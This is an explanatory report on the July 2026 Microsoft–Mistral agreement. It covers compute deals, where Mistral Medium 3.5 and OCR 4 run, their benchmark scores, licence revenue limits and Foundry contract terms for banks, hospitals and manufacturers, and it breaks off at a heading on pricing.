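# Mistral Models in Microsoft Products for Regulated Industries: The July 2026 Agreement

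## What Microsoft and Mistral agreed in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer of AI models, announced that they were expanding a partnership that began in 2024. In the headline of their joint announcement, they promised "enterprises and regulated industries frontier AI they can control" (Microsoft, 2026). Regulated industries are those, such as banking, health care and manufacturing, in which a regulator oversees how organisations handle data and keep services running. Frontier AI means models close to the best available.

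Two Mistral models were ready for use that day in Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform for choosing models and building applications with them. Mistral Medium 3.5 is a general-purpose model, and OCR 4 turns scanned documents into structured text. Medium 3.5 was also available in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents with little programming. The announcement mentions no other Copilot product, but some press coverage was less accurate. AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) says the models reach customers through Copilot, the office assistant, and *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts both models in both Foundry and Copilot Studio.

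Mistral is much smaller than Microsoft. In July, AFP described it as three years old, with 1,000 staff. Dastin, who interviewed both companies' leaders for Reuters, wrote that Mistral had so far pursued customers in manufacturing, finance and defence, and that its customers included the French armed forces. Microsoft runs Azure, one of the largest cloud platforms, where it already sells its own models and those of the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic.

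### Models, weights and hosts

A language model's weights are the many numbers, set during training, that it uses to calculate its output. Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may limit who can use them. Medium 3.5 is open-weight, but OCR 4 is not.

Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. The user's text goes to a server whose graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do the model's arithmetic quickly) already hold the weights in memory. The processors generate the reply a fragment at a time, and the server sends it back. Hosting means operating those servers, so the host handles every question and answer and can switch the service off. The company that trained the model may be the host, or it may handle none of the questions and answers.

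Cloud providers group their data centres into regions. A customer who picks a region in France chooses where the servers are, but not who runs them. On-premises means that the servers are on the customer's own site. A hospital that uses a cloud model to summarise its discharge letters sends them to a data centre run by another company. With an on-premises model, the letters stay in the hospital's machine room, but the hospital has to maintain the machines.

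### Microsoft as Mistral's tenant

The agreement covers computing capacity, models in Microsoft's products, and a choice of places to run them. Mistral is installing thousands of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs in Europe, and Microsoft has committed to using part of that capacity for AI development and to deliver its own cloud and AI services. The companies describe this commitment as "multibillion-dollar" in their joint announcement but give no exact figure.

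Vera Rubin is the newest generation of hardware from NVIDIA, the American company that supplies most AI chips. A day after the announcement, Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that production was still ramping up, with racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Oracle and Microsoft's Azure.

AFP's verb, "rent", describes the announcement better than "fund", which several outlets used for Microsoft's role in Mistral's expansion. *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026), a note for the research firm Futurum, gives the fullest account of the structure. It says Microsoft sees its role as something like that of an anchor tenant, the large shop that signs first in a new shopping centre and so helps the developer raise the money to build. According to the note, Microsoft's commitment follows the production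 ramp of Vera Rubin and is not a fixed multi-year contract. If so, a delay at NVIDIA would presumably hold up both Microsoft's spending and Mistral's machines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, confirmed to Reuters that the commitment brings the company no new shares in Mistral.

The deal seems to have helped Mistral bring in more money. Mistral told AFP that it gave the company "greater visibility" to speed up the financing of its data centres. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August five large European buyers (ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM) bought multi-year units of computing capacity that did not yet exist. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the investors in that round, who include Samsung and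 NVIDIA but not Microsoft.

The companies kept most of the figures to themselves:

- Microsoft declined to give the amount, as Tolomia (2026), in *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal*, reported, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, declined to give Reuters any specifics.
- "Thousands" is the only count of GPUs. It describes what Mistral is installing, and Microsoft's share of it is unknown.
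- The announcement contains no schedule for the new capacity.
- It names no bank, hospital or manufacturer that has signed up.

Mistral's public targets for its whole building programme are 200 megawatts by 2027 and one gigawatt, roughly the output of a French nuclear reactor, by 2030. These figures are sometimes quoted alongside the deal but are not specific to it.

### The French data centres

For regulated customers, the most important promise in the capacity deal is access to Mistral's data centres in France, but it is also the vaguest. Dastin wrote that Azure customers "will be able to" develop software using these data centres, which would give regulated industries an alternative to infrastructure under American control. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) says they will be able to do so "soon". The joint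 announcement is more guarded. It says that Microsoft will use Mistral's capacity in Europe for its own services and that Microsoft's customers will benefit from it, but it does not mention French sites or offer customers a way to choose them.

Mistral has data centres in France. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described two of them in May, both south of Paris: a 40-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, used for training, and a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis for inference, due to be fully running in the third quarter of 2026. According to NVIDIA, the first French deployment uses GB200 systems, which belong to the generation before Vera Rubin. Capacity reports that a planned data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, will house the Vera Rubin chips, though some may go to France too. The Vera Rubin capacity in the announcement could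 well be in a different country from the French data centres in the press reports.

The promise had no start date, and in early December 2026 it was still unclear whether any Azure customer had work running on Mistral's French machines. The companies have also not explained what such a customer would be buying. It could be an ordinary Azure service running on rented hardware, in which case Microsoft would remain the supplier and only the owner of the hardware would be French. Or Mistral could operate the service itself. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank that wants an alternative to American control.

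### Where the models run, and who sells them

The other two parts of the agreement concern software, and they fit together. Foundry and Copilot Studio bring the models to customers in the cloud. For everyone who cannot or will not send data there, Microsoft has Azure Local, software that runs Azure services on hardware at the customer's own site, and Foundry Local, the part of Foundry that runs models outside Microsoft's cloud. The announcement sets out three settings:

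- In the cloud, the model runs on Azure.
- In the cloud-connected setting it runs on the customer's Azure Local hardware, which keeps a link to Azure for services and operations when needed.
- Fully disconnected, it runs on the same kind of hardware without any connection to Microsoft's cloud or other outside networks.

With the two cloud products, that makes four routes to a Mistral model through Microsoft: Foundry, Copilot Studio, connected Azure Local and disconnected Azure Local. Microsoft says developers can use the same tools and interfaces in Foundry and Foundry Local, so a company has less to redesign when it moves an application from the cloud to its own servers. In the announcement's examples, a manufacturer could analyse production data on site to protect its designs or comply with export controls, and a hospital could keep patient records where its rules require.

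Accounts differ on which models the local routes include. Dastin wrote that businesses could run Mistral's "open" models on Azure Local, which would exclude OCR 4, a proprietary model. Patience says both Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 are available offline, and finds OCR 4 more interesting because vendors have generally kept proprietary models off customers' own hardware for fear of copying. Any company with enough GPUs could already download Medium 3.5 and run it without Microsoft, so for that model Microsoft is adding support and management.

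Medium 3.5 is no longer Mistral's strongest model. Mistral opened a preview of a much larger one, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October, and Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) on 29 October. The July announcement names only the two older models.

The companies also plan to sell jointly to large customers in Europe and elsewhere. Their announcement says they will pay for proofs of concept (small trials that test whether an application works), provide Azure credits and run workshops. The credits lower a customer's costs but can be spent only on Azure, so they also encourage customers such as hospitals to build there. According to Patience, Mistral will work through Microsoft's corporate sales teams and partner firms, especially in finance and manufacturing. Tolomia reports that Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that two-thirds of Mistral's customers already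 work with Microsoft. According to Smith, as reported in 李's *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局，与Mistral签署"数十亿美元"数据中心合作协议*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, Microsoft earns revenue from Azure's cloud services and Mistral from the use of its models.

According to that summary, Smith said European customers could rely entirely on Mistral's models and do without OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Patience reports a more cautious position from Microsoft, which regards Mistral as one option among several for sensitive work and will keep checking which model suits which task.

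### The 2024 partnership

Under their first agreement, a multi-year deal made in February 2024, Microsoft put Mistral's models on Azure and, according to its announcement, gave Mistral access to Azure's infrastructure to develop and deploy its next models. By July 2026, Mistral had its own data centres and Microsoft was renting from Mistral.

Microsoft also invested in Mistral, and the two companies at first described the investment differently. Mistral said Microsoft would take a minority stake, according to Reuters' *Microsoft partners with OpenAI's French rival Mistral* (2024). Microsoft confirmed the investment but said it held no stake. It later explained that the $16 million would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*.

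By then the European Commission, which was looking into deals between large digital companies and AI developers, had received the agreement and said it would analyse it. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer quoted by ITPro, pointed out that EU merger rules apply only where one company gains "decisive influence" over another. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also examined the partnership and decided in May 2024 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

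Stanciuc reads the absence of new shares in the 2026 deal as a careful response to EU regulators. This is a reporter's inference, but a reasonable one, since buying capacity gives Microsoft no additional votes. The purchase may still give Microsoft influence, because a customer that pays billions can matter more to a young company than a shareholder that once invested $16 million, regardless of how the deal is treated under merger law.

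### Control of what, and against whom?

In the announcement, Smith refers to Europeans keeping control over "their data, operations or digital future". Mistral's September funding announcement lists data that stays inside the organisation, models the customer can control and customise, private and predictable computing power, and finished systems the customer can audit. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, servers in France help keep data in France but don't prevent a supplier from retiring a model.

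Neither company's list identifies whom customers want protection from, and the answer varies. A manufacturer worries about competitors getting its designs. A hospital may want to keep patient records from everyone outside the hospital, including Microsoft's engineers. Since June 2026, European buyers have also had to consider the US government. That month, Dastin writes, a US decision paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, and technological independence became more urgent in Europe.

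Smith replied to Reuters that American and European technology together can provide "continuous and assured access". Mistral has since made a stricter offer of its own. It says it will operate a European deployment of Large 4 from end to end, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. That description excludes Microsoft as host, though the GPUs still come from an American company. A bank that reads the words "frontier AI they can control" therefore has to ask what it would control and whom that control would protect it against.

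## The models: capability, open weights and licence terms

Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* (2026). The model takes text and images and produces text, and companies can use it for tasks ranging from summarising letters to writing software. OCR 4 only reads documents. The public licence for Medium 3.5 excludes large companies, and Mistral provides OCR 4 only under contract.

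### Mistral Medium 3.5

Mistral used to offer separate models for chat, step-by-step reasoning and programming. Medium 3.5 does all three with one set of weights and has replaced the older models in Mistral's own chat assistant and coding tool.

Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, or weights. It is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to produce each fragment of text. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each fragment. Mistral's own Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters but activates 41 billion at a time. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*, a dense model costs more to run but is simpler to operate. Mistral says four GPUs are enough for Medium 3.5.

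The model's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 256k tokens. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, so the window holds very roughly 190,000 English words, enough for a bank to submit a long loan agreement and all its annexes together.

Developers set the reasoning effort with each request. At "none" the model answers immediately, while at "high" it first works through intermediate steps, which takes longer and uses more tokens. Mistral recommends the high setting for complex prompts and for agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task using other software. The model can use that software through function calls. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as a query for an account balance, and the customer's software runs the query and returns the result.

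Mistral has disclosed little about how it made the model. NVIDIA's entry lists the size, collection and labelling of both the training and test data as undisclosed.

The first release also had a wrong entry in a configuration file, which made the model worse on long inputs. Copies that others converted to another file format before the correction still have this problem. A company that runs its own copy has to notice and install such corrections, while in a cloud service the host is responsible for them.

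### OCR 4, from scanned page to usable fields

OCR stands for optical character recognition, the conversion of a picture of text into text that software can search and process. Mistral designed OCR 4 to record the layout as well, because a number from an invoice is of little use without its row and column. Take a hospital that receives scanned referral letters and wants the patient's name, the medication and the dose in its records system:

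1. The hospital sends the file, which can be a PDF, an image or one of several office formats.
2. OCR 4 divides each page into blocks. It gives every block a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle around it) and a type, such as title, table or signature.
3. It transcribes the text into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables.
4. It adds confidence scores for each page and each word.
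5. If the hospital wants named fields, it supplies a schema, a list of the fields and their formats. A second Mistral model, from the company's Small series, then fills in the fields from the transcribed text.
6. The hospital's software sends words with low scores to a member of staff, who can use the bounding box to find the place on the scan.

The fifth step is an optional extra that Mistral sells as Document AI. The second model could put a correctly transcribed dose in the wrong field, and the confidence scores presumably cover only the transcription. OCR 4 fits in a single container, a software package that includes everything it needs to run, but a hospital that wants the fields filled in offline would also need the second model, or its own software, on site.

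Mistral's published accuracy results are good, but Mistral produced most of them itself. OCR 4 scored 85.20 on OlmOCRBench, the highest overall score of the models Mistral tested. This public benchmark uses pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a given sentence appears in the output. OCR 4 also scored 93.07 on OmniDocBench, which compares the output with reference transcriptions, and 0.98 on Mistral's internal multilingual test. Mistral ran the competitors' systems itself. It also examined the mismatches in its own results and concluded that the benchmarks caused most of them. The reference text contains errors, and the scoring penalises formulas that look identical on the page but use different code. Mistral calls the totals "directional rather than definitive".

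Mistral also asked independent annotators to compare OCR 4 with each competitor on more than 600 documents in at least 12 languages, without telling them which system produced each output. On average, they preferred OCR 4 in 72% of comparisons. These preferences don't show how often the model gets an account number wrong, which a bank needs to know. Microsoft advertises in its catalogue that the model accurately reads cursive handwriting and notes written over printed forms, both common in hospitals, but Mistral's release post has no separate score for handwriting. Mistral advises customers to test the model on their own documents.

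The early users Mistral quotes are positive. Rogo, which makes AI software for finance, reports that OCR 4 matches the accuracy of leading document parsers on questions about charts and figures, at roughly an eighth of the cost. Mistral rules out some uses, including medical diagnosis, legal advice, high-stakes financial decisions and safety-critical systems. A bank can use OCR 4 to read a loan applicant's payslip, but Mistral does not intend it to be used to decide on the loan.

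OCR 4 has changed since the July announcement. Microsoft (2026) moved it from public preview to general availability in Foundry on 29 October, and the current version runs on newer weights, OCR 4.1. Customers that tested it in the summer would be wise to test it again.

### Mistral's own scores for Medium 3.5

Mistral reports two scores for Medium 3.5 in its model card, the description that accompanies the weights. One is 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then changes the code. It passes if the project's tests succeed afterwards.

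Mistral also reports 91.4% on τ³-Telecom, one of a family of tests in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and uses software tools to look up or change records. In the telecom version, the customers have problems with their phone service.

Medium 3.5 did much worse on the banking version of the same family of tests. The Decoder, describing Mistral's own comparison chart, writes that the model trails Anthropic's Claude models "badly" in banking scenarios. The banking agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents before it acts, so this test is closer than the telecom one to the work a bank might want to automate. The text of the model card gives the telecom score but no banking score.

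### How close it is to the frontier

Outside testers have ranked Medium 3.5 well below the best models since its release. *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, gives results from 1 May, two days after the release. It ranks the model 32nd of 46 overall and 10th of the 18 open-weight models. Medium 3.5 scored 64.7% on a subset of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with Mistral's figure of 77.6%. The two scores do not contradict each other, because the tasks and set-up were different, but the gap is a reason not to treat the higher figure as a fixed property of the model. In Vals AI's later rankings, Medium 3.5 is in the bottom third on all sixteen benchmarks listed.

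Artificial Analysis, another independent testing firm, combines nine demanding tests into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gave Medium 3.5 a score of 5. Google's closed model Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in late October. Medium 3.5 can be compared with the Chinese models indirectly. Nolan's (2026) *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* reports that Artificial Analysis rated the preview of Mistral's Large 4 roughly level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna. The preview scores 25, so those two models presumably score about 25 too, five times the score of Medium 3.5.

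The strongest Chinese open-weight models are close to the leading closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 on the index, a few points behind the closed models. These scores appear to come from an older version of the index, and scores from different versions cannot be compared directly.

Two Artificial Analysis comparison pages, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5* and *Mistral Medium 3.5 vs. Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)*, give results for individual tests. They also use earlier versions of the index, on which Medium 3.5 scored 14 or 15.

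| Test | What it measures | Medium 3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (Chinese, open-weight) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, earlier versions | Combined score | 14–15 | 35 | 26 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | −37 | −14 | 10 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 69% | 80% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents, with credit only if every part is right | 3% | 11% | no result |
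| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows in online software | 6% | 54% | no result |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 14% | 39% | 37% |

Artificial Analysis marks Google's score of 26 with an asterisk and has no result for several of the component tests, so that score is less certain than the others. Neither competitor is its maker's strongest model. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, four months before Medium 3.5.

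The AA-Omniscience result should worry regulated customers most. A score below zero means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though it could have declined to answer. A company should not rely on the model's memory, but it can reduce the problem by supplying the facts with each question.

Medium 3.5 does better against models of its own size. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析* gives comparable open-weight models a median score of 4, one point below Medium 3.5. It also describes Medium 3.5 as particularly expensive for its class. The index consists of hard tasks that many models fail, so a low score doesn't rule the model out for simpler work such as sorting or summarising letters.

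Medium 3.5 is not a frontier model, if that means one close to the best available, and it was not one in July. Mistral uses the term more loosely. It applies the label "frontier generalist" to both Medium 3.5 and the much cheaper Small 4 in its model list, as reproduced in ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to AI services. OCR 4 has a better claim to be close to the best in its narrower field, though the evidence comes mainly from Mistral.

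### Finance, medicine and safety

Vals AI's finance test gives a model the kind of questions an entry-level financial analyst would answer, along with tools for searching company filings. Medium 3.5 scored 46.1% in May, up from 18.1% for Mistral's earlier Large 3. On questions about case law, Medium 3.5 scored 44.2%, below Large 3's 61.4%, so a bank's legal department could reasonably prefer the older model.

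The model's medical ability is harder to judge. Neither Mistral's model card nor Vals AI's summary of its May results contains a medical score. Only one of the five tests in Artificial Analysis's healthcare index is specifically medical, and it measures reasoning over long medical texts. The other four are general tests that also count towards the firm's finance index. A hospital will learn more from trying the model on its own discharge letters.

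Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 contains no safety evaluation. It does not show how often the model refuses harmful requests or how well it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model later reads. A bank that processes documents from strangers would want to know how well the model resists such attacks. In its catalogue entry, NVIDIA tells developers to test the model for their own use before deployment.

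Mistral does publish a safety figure for the newer Large 4, which refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. Mistral took the measurements itself, and they cover only cybersecurity. They also apply only to the model as released, and anyone who holds the weights of an open model can train it further and weaken its refusals.

### Mistral Large 4

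Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, and Microsoft offered the model in Foundry as a public preview the same day. Microsoft says it was the first cloud provider to offer it. Foundry customers can therefore choose a newer general-purpose model than Medium 3.5.

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to Mistral's documentation (Microsoft lists 52 billion active). Its context window is a million tokens. On the current Intelligence Index it scores 26, compared with 5 for Medium 3.5, but it takes about four times as long per task and costs twice as much.

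Large 4's best results are in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 and 40% for GLM-5.3. Nolan reports 60.9% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1. Medium 3.5 scored zero when Artificial Analysis tested it. In a blind comparison of answers to programming tasks, human graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open models but chose the closed Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time.

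Mistral sometimes claims more than these figures support. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in particular. Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind two other models at 56% and 57%.

Stock also questioned whether companies can trust Chinese models, saying that they might become subject to export controls and that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some banks and hospitals will exclude Chinese models for such reasons. That leaves them far fewer downloadable models to choose from, and Mistral's claim to have the best open model built in the West is plausible.

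### Open weights, open source and proprietary models

The developer of a proprietary model keeps control of the weights, and customers use the model on terms they agree with the developer. OCR 4 is proprietary, although large customers can arrange with Mistral to run it on their own servers. If the licence allows it, anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model such as Medium 3.5 can test the model for as long as they like and keep using the same version.

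Open source is a stricter standard, which normally means that anyone may use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. For AI models, many advocates also expect information about the training data, because outsiders need it to properly study how a model was made or to build a similar one. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a project that rates how open models are, criticised Mistral on this point in April. It argued that Europe needs "AI-ready data, not more weights" and named the Swiss Apertus models as a more open alternative. The criticism predates Medium 3.5 but applies to that model too. A hospital cannot check, for instance, whether the training data contained patients' personal information.

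Mistral calls the Medium 3.5 licence "open-source" with exceptions for companies with large revenue. Under the usual definition, an open-source licence may not exclude any group of users, so these exceptions disqualify it.

The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with a piece of software if they keep the copyright notice. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which it used for its coding model Devstral 2, adds a revenue limit. A company has no rights under the licence if its "global consolidated monthly revenue" exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also covers modified versions of the model, whoever made them. Companies above it can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the models Mistral hosts.

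In the model card for Medium 3.5, Mistral refers to a licence of the same name and to large revenue, but gives no figure. The $20 million threshold is therefore well documented for Devstral 2 but only likely for Medium 3.5. Any company that plans to rely on the threshold should check the licence file supplied with the weights.

Growing firms can exceed the monthly revenue limit. A manufacturer that earns $18 million in most months may use the weights, but it loses that right after a single month at $21 million, at least until its revenue falls again. Under this licence, Mistral provides the model "as is", without a warranty, and accepts no liability for damage.

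### What a large bank may do with the weights

If the $20 million limit applies to Medium 3.5, a bank with €3 billion in yearly revenue would exceed it. The bank's revenue averages €250 million a month, more than ten times the limit at any likely exchange rate.

The bank's engineers can download the weights from Hugging Face, the website where Mistral publishes them, but the public licence gives the bank no right to run them, even for a trial, or to fine-tune them. The revenue limit also applies to every derivative, including compressed or altered copies from other companies. An engineer cannot avoid the limit by downloading the model privately, because the licence also counts the revenue of a user's employer. Using a small subsidiary would be risky because the word "consolidated" suggests the accounts of a whole group, although the licence does not state whether a parent company's revenue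 counts.

If the bank buys the model through Microsoft, its right to use the model comes from its Foundry agreement instead, so its revenue should not matter. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *mistral-medium-3-5*, lists the model as "Direct from Azure". Under Microsoft's model terms, customers receive the licence for models sold by Azure as part of their Foundry agreement.

The documents could be clearer about which terms apply. The catalogue entry also mentions the Modified MIT licence, probably to describe the public weights. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* cover products that customers use through a cloud provider. Under these terms, Mistral grants the licence, and the provider bills customers and handles requests. The bank should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing which terms apply and that the revenue limit does not apply.

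Even then, the bank has bought the use of a running model and has gained no rights to the public weights. This weakens one of the main arguments for open models. Stock told Nolan that business continuity is the top request from customers in regulated industries, who worry about losing access to closed models. Once a model's weights are public, he argued, "it's impossible to cut off access". The weights would remain available, but if the bank's agreement with Microsoft ended, it could not lawfully switch to a downloaded copy unless Mistral gave it a commercial licence. A firm with $15 million in monthly revenue could switch the same day, but a large bank that wants the same security has to negotiate the licence in advance.

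A bank could also choose a different model. Mistral released Large 3 and Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limit. Microsoft tells customers that they can export the weights of Large 3 from Foundry to use on their own premises, subject to Mistral's licensing, and can fine-tune the model freely. Small 4 scores 4 on the current Intelligence Index, one point less than Medium 3.5, and Artificial Analysis estimates that it costs about 4 cents per task, compared with $1.04 for Medium 3.5. The two models may differ more on easier work, which a hard test does not measure well. Still, a bank that chooses Small 4 because it wants a permanent right to its own copy may give up less capability than the models' names suggest.

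### Customising the models

In July, Microsoft and Mistral promised that customers would be able to customise the models. Microsoft gave Patience a narrower account. Access to Mistral's models in Foundry was for inference only, it told him, although customers could add retrieval and tuning. Distillation was not available. These methods change a system to very different degrees:

- Retrieval leaves the weights alone. Software searches the customer's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from the bank's current rules and not from memory.
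- Tuning, or fine-tuning, continues the training on the customer's own examples. An insurer might use thousands of past claims letters to teach the model its categories and house style. This changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones.
- In distillation, a large model answers a great many questions and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. The customer ends up with a separate model that is cheaper to run.

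Developers tend to restrict distillation because it lets a customer transfer some of a model's ability to another model. Microsoft had introduced distillation in June for its own MAI models. Patience notes that Mistral would ultimately decide whether to allow it for Mistral's models. He advises companies to distinguish what they can deploy today from the full customisation and control that the announcement implies.

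None of this matters much to companies below the revenue limit. They can download Medium 3.5 and fine-tune it with standard tools, and Hugging Face already lists 13 fine-tuned versions and 34 compressed ones. The licence lets them use the model "without restriction", which appears to include distillation. A company above the limit needs a commercial licence and should check that it covers these uses. The Modified MIT text does not settle whether a distilled model, which contains none of the original weights, counts as a derivative.

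Mistral also sells customisation directly through Mistral Forge, which it says is the same environment it used to train Large 4. OCR 4 is less adaptable. Customers can define their own fields and instructions for the output, but Mistral does not offer fine-tuning of the model in its release post.

A bank that tunes Medium 3.5 in Foundry may spend months preparing examples and checking the results. The tuned version would still be a derivative of Mistral's weights, so the bank should find out before starting whether it could move that version out of Foundry.

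## Microsoft Foundry and Copilot Studio: who hosts the models and whose contract applies

A bank that uses Medium 3.5 in Foundry sends its prompts to servers that Microsoft runs, and Microsoft is its supplier. If the bank uses the model in Copilot Studio, its prompts leave Microsoft's systems and go to Mistral, under Mistral's contract. Constellation Research listed the two products side by side in its summary of the July deal, so a reader could reasonably assume that the same terms applied to both.

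### What "Direct from Azure" means

Foundry's catalogue contains more than 1,900 models in two categories. Microsoft hosts the models it labels "Direct from Azure", including Medium 3.5, and sells them under its Product Terms, the standard conditions for its cloud services. Other companies, research laboratories and volunteers supply the rest, which Microsoft calls models from partners and community.

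Microsoft supports the models it sells and charges for them on the customer's Azure bill. It also covers them with its own service-level agreements, which are contractual commitments on matters such as uptime and usually give the customer a credit if the supplier misses them. Microsoft reviews these models against its own responsible AI standards. Partners support and maintain their own models, and usually check them too. Service levels vary for partner models, and customers pay for the models through Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's store for other companies' products.

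The label is a weaker guide to hosting, because many partner models also run on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft says it acts as the data processor for prompts and output when customers reach a model through an interface that Microsoft manages. Under EU law, a data processor handles personal data on a customer's behalf and on the customer's instructions.

Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, belong to the partner category. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic remains the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs even when a customer chooses the version hosted on Azure. Automatic safeguards can also send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff for review. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and whose client, a large bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. This is one anonymous post, but Microsoft can avoid this kind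 of objection with Medium 3.5 because the bank deals with a supplier it has already approved.

Customers can't tell from the Mistral name which category a model is in. Document AI, which Moneypenny (2025) announced that August, was the first in a series of Mistral models that Microsoft fully hosts and manages. Microsoft's catalogue entry *mistral-medium-2505* places the older Mistral Medium 3 in the partner category. A company that moves from Medium 3 to Medium 3.5 therefore changes its contractual position as well as its model.

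Microsoft is inconsistent about when its own terms apply. In its catalogue overview, it calls all models from other companies "Non-Microsoft Products", subject to whatever terms come with them. Elsewhere, it applies that label only to models it does not sell directly, which fits the rest of its documentation better. It also says that customers buy Direct from Azure models through Azure's billing system, but that these purchases "aren't subject to Azure service terms". A bank that asks Microsoft to confirm in writing which licence applies should ask about this in the same letter.

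### Mistral's conditions inside the Foundry contract

Foundry customers also accept some conditions that protect Mistral. In its model terms, Microsoft lists several that could cause trouble for regulated customers:

- Customers may not perform "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of Mistral's models. A bank that wants to know how well Medium 3.5 resists prompt injection would have to test for exactly that. Testing its own application may be allowed, but the wording does not draw that line.
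- Customers may not send personal information about children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, without a parent's or guardian's consent. The sentence is badly constructed, and a strict reader could conclude that consent makes no difference. A children's hospital should settle the point before it sends a single discharge letter.
- Mistral gives no warranty that the output is accurate, complete or suitable for the customer's needs.
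- Customers may not resell the model as a standalone product without Mistral's written consent.

In return, Mistral promises to defend customers and cover their costs if someone claims its models infringe a patent, copyright or trademark, or misuse a trade secret. The promise does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data, from changes anyone other than Mistral made to the model or its output, or from combining the model with software that Mistral neither supplied nor approved. An insurer that tunes the model and edits the model's letters before posting them could fall under two of these exceptions. The promise refers to claims about the models, and it is unclear how far it covers claims about text the models produce.

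The customer must notify Mistral promptly of a claim and let Mistral run the defence. The customer must also cover Mistral's costs if the customer's use of the model breaks the terms and leads to a claim.

### Preview status and the catalogue's limits

In August 2026, Microsoft listed 17 Mistral models in Foundry. Fifteen were generally available, and the two from the July announcement, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, were still in preview. OCR 4 has since left preview, but it was unclear whether Medium 3.5 had done so by early December.

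The Direct from Azure label offers less assurance when a model is in preview. Microsoft usually provides previews without a service-level agreement, so some of its good standard terms may not yet apply to the model a bank is using. In the OpenAI section of its model list, Microsoft advises against using previews in production and says it will move all preview deployments to later versions. If it treats Mistral's previews the same way, a bank could spend weeks checking Medium 3.5's answers and then be moved to a different version.

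Microsoft's entry for Medium 3.5 also gives two different context windows. The description gives 256k tokens, as Mistral does, but the table beside it lists 128k. The table also limits output to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. If the table is right, a long loan agreement with all its annexes might not fit in the context window. The output limit could be a bigger problem, because if the intermediate steps of the high reasoning setting count towards it, the model could run out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

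The table may be wrong. Every Mistral model in the catalogue with a stated output limit has the same one, 4,096 tokens, which looks like a default value. The table also lists the input types of Medium 3.5 as PDF and image, the same as for OCR 4, and omits text, which a chat model accepts. A developer can check in an afternoon by submitting a long document and asking for a long answer, and should do so before designing an application around either figure.

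### What the models cost

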